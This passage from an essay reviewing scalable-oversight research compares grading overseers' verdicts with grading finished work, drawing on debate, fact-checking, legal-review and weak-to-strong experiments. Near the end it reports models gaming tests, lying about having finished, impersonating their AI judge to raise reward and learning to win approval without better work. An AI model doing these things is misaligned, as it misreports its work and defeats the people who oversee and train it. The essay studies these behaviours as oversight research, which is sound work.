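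| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It initially leaned toward rejecting solutions, and its most common improvement was accepting correct ones it had rejected.

Only three of the five pairs benefited from a critic, although the stronger model in every pair was better at checking answers than at producing them. In those three, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism without testing it.

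One problem shows how a critic's objection can help the judge. The task was to construct a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which certain subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program checked whether the total was too small by comparing it with the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a case with three points and a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced the case through the code and rejected the program.

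The opposite happened in another pair. The critic correctly said that a program gave a wrong answer when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, drew up a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The program did not do this, but the judge accepted the program with high confidence.

In the three pairs that gained from debate, a critic's opening statement was enough to produce the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later rebuttals, 94 to 99 percent of verdicts stayed the same. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. The original instructions encouraged scepticism, which made judges reject many more correct solutions but not many more wrong ones. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank but remained significant.

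Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics problems, but even on olympiad problems from the last few months, models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out the same difficulty.

### Which kinds of help people can use

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters recruited online judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 single sentences that Google's Gemini had written in response to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference grades. The study used sentences because reliable grades for whole responses were harder to get.

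Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, and the average rater on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3 percent. Using the raters' vote on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest was right on 89.3 percent of sentences, better than either alone. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the cut-off using the same sentences they scored.

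They then tested which parts of the AI's work would help raters on the difficult sentences. Nine groups each saw different parts, and a tenth worked unaided.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and chosen quotations | 73.3% |
| Two opposing write-ups, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | 64.9% |

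Only the search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement. A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3 percent for the unaided group, which would cut the gain from six points to four.

Other groups saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, and they over-relied on the AI, which Jain and colleagues define as doing worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong. The opposing write-ups did not cause over-reliance, but they also didn't help when the AI was right. They were about twice as long as any other version, and raters may have ignored much of the text. A bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce over-reliance.

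A larger group of raters then used the quotations, and combining their majority vote with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the new group included people who had taken part before and was compared with raters from the first round. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent in the first. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than unaided raters.

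Raters could also call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but Jain and colleagues counted both as "inaccurate" when scoring. The finer labels could matter to someone editing the text, because an unsupported sentence may only need a source, while an inaccurate one needs a different claim.

### Verdicts tied to a remedy

A verdict is more useful if it includes the next step. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a review task in which the type of defect largely determines the remedy. The documents were court filings from companies that buy unpaid debts, not AI output. If a debtor doesn't respond to the company's lawsuit, the company can request a default judgment, and the court has to check the filing without hearing from the debtor.

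The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In a sample of more than 90 requests, 6 had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had not rejected any for failing the requirements the researchers checked.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the filing. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, some students with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant judged requirements 5.3 percentage points more accurately on average and took about a quarter less time. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences may be due to chance.

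The students could mark each requirement only as satisfied or not. The researchers sorted the possible defects into those that should make the court reject the claim, those that should reduce the amount, and those that call for an amended complaint. Each group of students produced 204 case reviews.

| Consequence of the defect | Reviews with the defect | Hit rate without help | Hit rate with help | False-alarm rate without help | False-alarm rate with help |
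|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the claim | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Amend the complaint | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The small numbers limit what can be concluded, since the rise from 73 to 82 percent is one more defect caught out of 11. For claims that should be reduced, students caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it. Accuracy in that category rose only from 90 to 91 percent because most cases had no such defect. For amendments, the main gain was that students objected to fewer sound filings.

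A claim needs reducing when the company asks for more in its default request than in its original complaint. A reviewer who notices the mismatch has already read the lower figure, so her verdict is close to a repair. An amendment requires the company to supply what is missing, such as evidence of the debtor's last known address. The students in the experiment, however, did not reduce any amounts or correct any complaints.

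### After a correct rejection

The six experiments used very different drafts and verdicts.

| Experiment | Who wrote the drafts | Share of drafts with faults | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A model, honest people and deliberately misleading people | All the misleading summaries; no independent count for the rest | Located errors and a rating from 1 to 7 |
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, with some bugs added by people | All | Located errors |
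| Recchia and colleagues | Mostly models, some experts | From 31 to 72 percent in the sets shown above | Correct or flawed, and a located error |
| Elasky and colleagues | A stronger model | Probably 26 to 39 percent, judging by the proposers' own scores | Correct or incorrect |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini | As they occurred in a realistic sample | Accurate or inaccurate, after merging finer labels |
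| Worledge and colleagues | Companies suing over debts | 5, 9 and 22 percent for the three kinds of defect | Satisfied or not, for each requirement |

None of these studies shows whether the overseer could have corrected the draft. Saunders and colleagues had the model, not the labellers, rewrite the summaries. Large models improved their own summaries when given a good criticism, while small models showed little or no improvement. Jain and colleagues did not ask their raters to correct inaccurate sentences, although a quotation that proves a sentence wrong will often contain the right fact.

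Elasky and colleagues come closest to measuring what the overseer could have done, because they recorded how often each judge solved the tasks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63 of every 100 logic puzzles. If the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, caught all 37 wrong solutions and tried those puzzles itself, it would solve about 5 of them at its own success rate of 13 percent, for a total of 68. Qwen3.5-122B got 26 of every 100 programs wrong. If its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, caught all 26 and tried them itself, it would fix about 17, for a total of 91.

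Both estimates are rough. Problems the stronger model gets wrong are probably harder than average, which would lower the number of repairs, but a critic's objection might help the judge find the solution. Debate improved each judge's verdicts by 14 points, but a team that had to deliver finished work would probably gain much more from debate on the programs than on the puzzles.

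## Do the two grades agree when one experiment yields both?

When questions have known answers, researchers can get close to both grades from one experiment by computing the team's accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. In the earlier formula, these accuracies are 1 − fk and hr, respectively. With two options, rejecting one answer selects the other, so r and k both equal 1 and the two accuracies give the false-alarm rate f and the hit rate h directly. With more options, they give only the products fk and hr.

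### Showing people the model's two likeliest answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to about 420 people recruited online. The questions covered graduate-level science, long stories, facts to look up, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Some were multiple choice, and others needed a short written answer.

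Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, because human input should matter most there. On 122 of these questions, people without help were right 28.4 percent of the time and the model was right 37.7 percent of the time. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and were right 38.3 percent of the time. This help worked when graded on final answers, since people who had it scored 9.9 points higher than people without it and slightly higher than the model.

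The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions, so those 46 accounted for about 6.6 points of the 9.9-point overall gain. Someone who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 37.7 percent, less than a point below the people who had help. Xu and colleagues also found that participants settled on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

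For the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer only those on which it was less than 80 percent confident, and the model then combined the answers into a final one. On 16 questions about long stories, a majority vote of unaided people was right on 6 and this method on 10. But the model alone was also right on 10, and it passed only 0.5 percent of the smaller questions about these stories to people. The 25-point improvement therefore came almost entirely from the model.

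On 17 transcripts that might contain deception, the method got none right, while unaided people got 9 and the model alone 14. The task was to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, yes or no. Guessing would get about half right, so the combined answers probably didn't address the question. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions, none of which was about suspicious behaviour. The score of zero therefore doesn't measure whether the participants could spot deception.

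Xu and colleagues also tried sending each question to people or the model, whichever seemed more likely to be right. On 952 questions, this raised accuracy from the model's 68.9 percent to only 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78 percent. The model's confidence also predicted poorly which questions those were, and on the deception transcripts it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

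The participants were not experts, and each group of questions was small. People in the unaided group could also search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so their 28.4 percent is not a pure measure of what people can do alone.

### Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments with two-option questions, which show the hit rate more directly. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The model answered 75 percent correctly, so an overseer who accepted every answer would have scored the same.

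In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a confidence level, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still significantly below the model's 75 percent.

Each participant answered one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. Of the 192 participants, 72 got that question right, a hit rate of 38 percent. Given the overall score of 71 percent, they must have been right on about 82 percent of the questions GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent. They corrected 72 errors but turned about 100 right answers into wrong ones, for an oversight gain of about −4 points.

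Even 38 percent overstates how well participants checked. The researchers read the 72 conversations, and in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had apparently clicked the wrong option, consulted an outside source, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 people, or 21 percent of all participants, who caught the error by questioning the model, often by drawing out contradictions.

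Half of the participants had also read an argument for each option before the conversation. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 for the others, and there was no significant overall benefit. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong. But the people who read them gave less accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. People who trust a model that is right 75 percent of the time will tend to do well on that measure. A researcher who graded final answers would therefore see little reason to provide the arguments, one who graded how well people caught the model's errors would recommend them, and one who graded the probabilities would advise against them.

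The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's written answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. This group scored 73 percent and the other group scored 74 percent. Ten other people researched the questions without an AI answer. They scored 73 percent as a group, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

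These scores are almost identical, although one group had never seen the model's answers. Reading the answer raised people's confidence ratings for it, and on average the research raised them further, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. The pattern was the same for participants who were paid an extra $15 for every correct answer.

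Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39 percent of the guiding questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

*Confirmation bias* also re-examines the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.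 This would raise the team's score without anyone catching an error in the model's reasoning, and the benefit would shrink as models came to know everything the participants knew. The evidence is only correlational, and people probably asked more about harder questions. On the timed reading questions, where participants had little knowledge to draw on, the length of the conversation made no difference.

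### Scoring a criticism by the correction it leads to

Criticism can also receive both grades. When researchers test how well models criticise solutions, they often score only the final verdict, so a critique counts as good if it correctly calls the solution right or wrong. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people judge the quality of critiques from one such test, CriticBench, directly in *RealCritic*.

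| Quality, as judged by people | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The two grades disagreed on 40.6 percent of the critiques. About two-thirds of the critiques with a right verdict were good, compared with more than three-quarters of those with a wrong verdict. So in this sample, a right verdict was no sign of a good critique. For instance, a critique might usefully point out a gap in the working but wrongly conclude that the final answer is wrong.

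Tang and colleagues therefore built a test that doesn't grade the verdict. A model reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions that are right. The questions come from five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, all with known answers. Of the models they tested, all now old, only OpenAI's o1-mini improved its own solutions by criticising them, and the others sometimes made theirs worse.

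The corrected solution is a final artifact, so a model that writes a poor critique but can solve the problem itself will still do well. Tang and colleagues wrote their instructions to discourage models from solving the problem from scratch, and checked whether they had done so. But a model that describes an error correctly and can't fix it will still do badly. Researchers could separate the two skills by giving every critic's comments to the same reviser, as Tanveer did by having Flash-Lite revise after each reviewer's critique.

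### A design that records both grades

All the experiments above depend on known answers. For free-form work, researchers need experts and must record the overseer's verdict before she changes anything. The design below combines steps that researchers already use separately, but it is not a published protocol. Suppose a model drafts one memo on each of 40 rent disputes, and 40 tenant organisers review ten memos each. Half of the organisers also see an AI critic's criticisms of each draft, and the researchers want to know whether the critic helps.

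1. **Fix the drafts.** The model writes each memo once, and the researchers keep it. Several organisers review the same draft, as contractors did with the buggy programs in McAleese and colleagues' study.
2. **Record the verdict before editing.** The organiser says whether she would change the memo before filing it, names any fault and states how confident she is. The software saves her answers and only then lets her edit. The question resembles one in *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which asks an editor whether a model's answer needs changes before it can be accepted. Asking for the fault is standard in studies of planted errors, and *Confirmation bias* saved people's confidence at each stage.
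3. **Log the edits.** The software saves every change and when it happened. The researchers behind *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* did this for 869 sessions and grouped about 236,000 edits into 3,941 bursts. A new burst began when the writer paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. For the memos, the log would show whether an organiser changed the passage she had objected to.
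4. **Grade drafts and final memos blind.** Lawyers agree in advance on what makes a memo acceptable. They then grade the drafts and finished memos in one shuffled pile, without knowing which is which, and no lawyer sees two versions of the same memo. Patwardhan and colleagues concealed authorship in a similar way when professionals compared a model's work with an expert's.
5. **Measure the model alone and people alone.** The lawyers' grades for the untouched drafts already supply the model-alone baseline. For the other baseline, a separate group of organisers writes 40 memos from scratch. All the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis have both.
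6. **Record the time.** The software times checking and editing separately. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise kept the time an expert takes to review a deliverable apart from the time she needs to produce one.

Each organiser reviews ten drafts, so each group of 20 completes 200 reviews, and each draft gets five reviews per group. Suppose 24 of the 40 drafts are acceptable. The table shows invented results in which organisers leave every draft they accept unchanged.

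| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts flagged | 40 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Flagged faulty drafts with the real fault named | 32 of 40 | 36 of 64 |
| Flagged faulty drafts repaired | 20 of 40 | 24 of 64 |
| Acceptable drafts flagged | 12 of 120 | 30 of 120 |
| Flagged acceptable drafts spoiled | 3 of 12 | 9 of 30 |
| Hit rate (h) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
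| Repair rate (r) | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Damage rate (k) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 74% | 77% |
| Final memos acceptable | 137 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| Oversight gain, in points | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Minutes per memo, checking and editing | 12 + 9 | 17 + 17 |

The critic improved the organisers' verdicts but made the finished memos slightly worse. The share of correct verdicts rose by three percentage points, and d′, which accounts for false alarms, rose from 1.3 to 1.5. With the critic, organisers flagged 24 more faulty drafts, but they named the real fault in only 4 more and repaired only 4 more. They also flagged 18 more acceptable drafts and spoiled 6 more of these.

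A study that recorded only the final memos would show 137 against 135 but not the reason for the difference. The full record shows that the organisers were no worse at repairs. If every repair came from a draft whose fault the organiser had named, each group repaired about two-thirds of the faults it understood. But the critic often led organisers to reject a bad memo for the wrong reason, so a more accurate critic would probably help more than lessons in editing.

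The time log makes the critic look worse. The organisers spent about four hours for each extra good memo without the critic, and about seven and a half with it. If organisers writing from scratch produced 12 good memos out of 40, or 30 percent, both teams would still do much better than people alone, and better than the model's 60 percent. A researcher who compared only those averages would conclude that both kinds of oversight work and that the critic makes little difference.

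Lawyers would have to grade the 40 drafts, the 40 memos that people wrote from scratch and the 146 edited memos, 226 in all. With three lawyers per memo, that is 678 readings, compared with 120 if the study scored only accept-or-reject verdicts. Checking whether each named fault was real would add work.

A real study would also need more reviews. The difference between 137 and 135 memos could easily be due to chance, and a damage rate based on 3 spoiled memos out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. Including more acceptable drafts would improve the estimate of the damage rate, since only those drafts can produce false alarms.

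Real organisers will also edit some memos they have accepted, which can fix a fault they never noticed or introduce a new one. The formula has no term for either. The design keeps the verdict, the log and the two grades for each memo, so the researchers can count these cases separately instead of attributing them to the organiser's checking.

### Does giving a verdict first change how people edit?

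Asking for a verdict could change the work the researchers want to measure. An organiser who has just called a memo acceptable may be reluctant to change it, even if she notices a problem while rereading. One who has named a single fault may fix it and stop looking. The question may also prompt people to look for faults they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate.

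Some evidence suggests that small changes before editing starts can affect how people edit. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, some people knew whether the abstract they were revising came from an AI and others did not. Among those with at least a master's degree, knowing that it came from an AI was associated with 16 percentage points less restructuring and 19 points more swapping of one phrase for another. People's beliefs about their own skill may matter too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, authors who said they could often recognise AI writing edited it more than those who said they could not, although this difference did not hold up once the researchers controlled for confidence and how readable people found the text.

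The same logs suggest that editing helps weak passages and harms strong ones. On all five measures of writing quality, edits to passages that started in the top quarter lowered the score on average. This drop looks like the damage rate in the formula, but part of it may be a statistical artefact, because passages with unusually high scores tend to score lower after any change, and those with unusually low scores tend to score higher.

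None of these studies compared people who gave a verdict before editing with people who edited without giving one. In *Confirmation bias*, every participant answered before hearing from the model and still moved strongly towards its answers, so answering first doesn't guarantee an independent final judgment. But without a group that skipped this step, the experiment can't show whether answering first made people more independent.

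The researchers could test this in the memo study by randomly assigning another group of organisers to start editing at once, without giving a verdict. The lawyers would grade this group's final memos in the same pile as the others. If those memos are about as good as the ones from the group that gave verdicts, asking for a verdict probably had little effect on quality. If the quality differs, the measured oversight gain applies only to workplaces that require a sign-off before anyone edits.

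Asking for the verdict after the editing would avoid the problem, but the organiser might then remember a fault she found while rewriting as one she saw at the start. Researchers could also have people judge some memos and edit others. Giving a verdict would then not affect the editing, but researchers could not calculate a repair rate, because they would not know which faults the organiser had noticed in the edited memos.

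### Testing overseers later, without help

Even a study with both grades measures only what people do while they have the AI critic. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes testing people again later on new material without AI. His proposal concerns people who check whether claims are true, but the same test could apply to organisers who check memos.

In his design, researchers randomly divide people into four groups. One practises with an AI that gives its verdict first. Another sees the evidence and must judge each claim before the same AI reveals its verdict. A third practises without AI, and the last spends the same amount of time on something unrelated. One or two weeks later, everyone judges claims without AI help. These claims are new, so people can't do well by remembering the old answers.

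Trattner separates the difference in later performance between groups from how much the AI helps people while they have it. In his invented example, people score 70 percent on the later test after practising with the AI, 70 percent after practising without it and 60 percent after no practice, and having the AI available adds 20 points. Practising with the AI was as good as ordinary practice and better than none, but most of the advantage people had with the AI disappeared without it. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to people who practised without AI.

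He gives reasons to expect that AI help can weaken skills, and reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. In one experiment, high-school students with unrestricted access to an AI did better on math practice problems than students who never had it, but worse once it was taken away. A more carefully designed AI tutor largely avoided the harm. Another study found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards, but other things may have changed at the same time. In an experiment on decision-making, people gained from AI help and showed no loss of skill afterwards.

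The later test would show whether the critic had taught the organisers to find faults or had been finding the faults for them. Trattner also recommends varying whether the AI's advice is right independently of the item's difficulty, because people who practise with an AI that never errs can't learn when to overrule it. His test covers only judgments, so a version for memos would also need to let people edit. An organiser who has relied on a critic to suggest rewordings might still recognise a bad paragraph a month later but be less able to write a better one.

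## Which grade shows whether oversight is keeping up with stronger models?

Suppose the tenant organiser oversees memos for several years while the model's developer releases stronger versions. The memos she files will probably improve every year. They would also improve if she stopped reading the drafts, so we can't tell from better memos alone whether her oversight has kept up.

Bowman and colleagues describe scalable oversight as reliable supervision "in the form of labels, reward signals, or critiques" that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Checking whether a method meets that standard requires comparing overseers across models of different strength, and the result can depend on whether researchers grade the final artifact or the overseer's verdicts.

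### The case for grading the finished work

Bowman and colleagues argued for grading the team's answers because reliably good answers are a success in themselves. They thought such answers could probably also be used to train the model, given enough examples and a large enough base model.

That forecast about training is incomplete. Suppose organisers file 100 memos and 78 are good. A company that trains on all 100 also trains on the 22 bad ones, and removing those requires a verdict on which memos are bad. The model also can't learn everything that people add. If an organiser mentions that her boiler failed in January, training on her memo won't tell the model when the next tenant's boiler failed, and may lead it to make up such details.

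Grading the artifact does capture work that a verdict can't record. In Zhou and colleagues' website study, users improved the documents by answering questions before the model had written anything, so there was no draft to judge. The artifact is also what people use. The tribunal, for example, reads the filed memo without learning how many faults the organiser noticed.

However, the model's skill and the person's own skill both raise the same grade. Most of the ten-point improvement that Xu and colleagues measured came from questions the model had already got right. The table gives an invented example of how this can hide a decline in oversight. The organisers repair half of the faults they catch and raise no false alarms, but catch fewer faults as the model improves.

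| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable drafts | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Acceptable final memos | 70% | 77.5% | 91% |
| Oversight gain, in points | 20 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Share of the shortfall closed | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The final memos get better every year while the organisers get worse at catching faults. The oversight gain does fall, but it would also fall if the hit rate stayed at 80 percent, from 20 points to 12 and then 4, because a better model leaves fewer faults to fix. The last row corrects for this by dividing the gain by the shortfall, the share of drafts that were unacceptable. In the earlier notation, this is

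(Q − a) / (1 − a) = hr − fk × a / (1 − a)

With a constant hit rate, this figure would have stayed at 40 percent in all three years. False alarms matter more as models improve because of the last term. When 95 percent of drafts are good, a / (1 − a) is 19, so if organisers wrongly flag and spoil 1 percent of good drafts, the share closed falls by 19 percentage points.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to measure how much training improves a model, and calls the result the closed fraction. Applied to finished work, the calculation makes teams that use different models easier to compare, but it still combines catching faults with fixing them.

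### The case for grading verdicts

The labels, reward signals and critiques in Bowman and colleagues' definition are all verdicts. When a model is trained on human feedback, people usually rate its outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Nobody edits the outputs, so an overseer's skill at editing has no effect on what the model learns. That is why Team A, which gave accurate verdicts, overtook Team B, which had good editors, once both teams kept only the drafts they accepted.

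Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who ran the fact-checking experiments with Gemini's sentences, judge human-AI teamwork by whether people and AI together give a stronger signal for training, evaluating and monitoring models than either gives alone. They also think people will have to keep judging even if AI raters become more accurate, because something is a human value only if people hold it. A reader replied that people contradict themselves, and that a strong enough AI could predict what a committee of reviewers would say, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check whether the prediction was right.

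Their argument works for verdicts about what the organiser wants, but a lawyer can still correct her verdicts about the law.

The main problem with training on verdicts is that a model can learn to win approval without doing better work. In 2024, researchers found that training on human approval can lead people to approve more of a model's answers without making more of them correct. Since then, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have seen a model in training learn to impersonate its AI judge, which raised its reward while its solutions got worse. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. Strong models therefore still produce work that only looks finished,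 though these figures don't show that training on approval caused the behaviour.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect training on human feedback to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model writes 1,000 memos and 200 are faulty. Of these, 160 have a fault the organisers always notice, such as an irrelevant ruling, and 40 misstate the law in a way they never notice. Their hit rate is 80 percent. The company then trains the model on their verdicts, and it stops making nine in ten of the noticeable mistakes but keeps making all the hidden ones. The next 1,000 memos contain 16 noticeable faults and 40 hidden ones, and the hit rate falls to 29 percent.

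The organisers are as skilled as before, and the model has become much better, with its share of faulty memos down from 20 percent to 5.6 percent. Yet an overseer who caught 80 percent of the faults before the model's training now misses most of those that remain. If training also taught the model to write more persuasively about points of law it had got wrong, the number of hidden faults would rise above 40.

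A hit rate measured on a fixed set of drafts is therefore out of date once a company has trained the model on the overseers' verdicts. Researchers can measure it again on the new model's drafts and have the same overseers review some of the old ones. If the overseers still catch 80 percent of the old faults, a lower hit rate on the new drafts reflects a change in the faults rather than in the overseers. Even a correct verdict can leave the team without a usable artifact, as when an organiser rejects a faulty memo the night before the hearing and has nothing to file.

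### What the verdicts reward

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong grade for an oversight method. Their example is OpenTrust, a method in which an AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, the model argued for the correct answer over 90 percent of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been over 90 percent accurate without doing any oversight.

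They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does with the judge by being truthful:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, and training on this judge's verdicts would give the AI no reason to prefer the truth.

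The same measure applies to memos if we replace the probabilities with how often an overseer accepts good and faulty drafts. The formula becomes log((1 − f) / (1 − h)), which is about 1.5 for Team A, 0.4 for Team B and 0.17 for Team C. This is the logarithm of the multiplier in *Odds Law*, so the verdicts that give a model the strongest incentive to write good memos also improve the accepted drafts the most.

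Sudhir and colleagues also tried to find out whether an oversight method will keep working as models get stronger. They measure an AI's strength by the average score it would earn from the judge:

EAS = q × log(p_true) + (1 − q) × log(p_false)

Here q is how often the AI argues for the true answer. A method whose score difference rises with the AI's strength should give stronger models more reason to be truthful. In their experiment, the difference rose for debate but not for consultancy, which also did worse than a judge who answered without any AI. They think talking with the consultant may have made the judge easier to manipulate.

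The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and Sudhir and colleagues instructed the dishonest AIs to argue for a false answer. A model that learned in training to mislead people might lie more skilfully. The measure also needs a good and a bad answer to the same question, which are easy to get in mathematics. For memos, someone would have to write or find faulty versions as convincing as the sound ones.

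### Training on the verdicts and grading the result

Training a model on the verdicts shows more directly whether they are good enough to train on. Cotra's proposal would do this with people as supervisors, but most experiments since have used a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their grade is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

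PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the organiser's neighbours write good memos 30 percent of the time by themselves, a model trained on their corrections does so 60 percent of the time, and a model trained on lawyers' corrections does so 80 percent of the time. The neighbours' corrections have recovered 30 points of the 50-point gap, so PGR is 0.6. A score of 0 means the model is no better than its supervisors, and 1 means it is as good as if experts had trained it.

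On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse when the strong model had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to judging a memo.

A model can do better than its labels because it may already be able to do the task. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only has to bring out this ability in the strong model. This is useful if it works, but it means that a good trained model doesn't prove its supervisors could tell good work from bad. They might have mislabelled many examples and been lucky in how the model generalised, and they would not be able to tell if the next model generalised badly.

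PGR can also include gains that training did not produce. If the model in the example wrote good memos 60 percent of the time before training, the neighbours' corrections would have achieved nothing, but PGR would still be 0.6. Chen and colleagues' closed fraction would be 0, because it is measured from the untrained model's score rather than the supervisor's.

Other work suggests weak supervision becomes less effective as the gap between supervisor and student grows. In image-recognition experiments, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that performance gap recovered (PGR) was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student could be, and fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main theoretical limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and a strong model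 can overfit to weak labels if it trains on them too long.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably know human behaviour well enough to copy people's mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have learned how to copy a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included much human text that showed how to do the tasks well, and a superhuman model could have no such examples of superhuman work.

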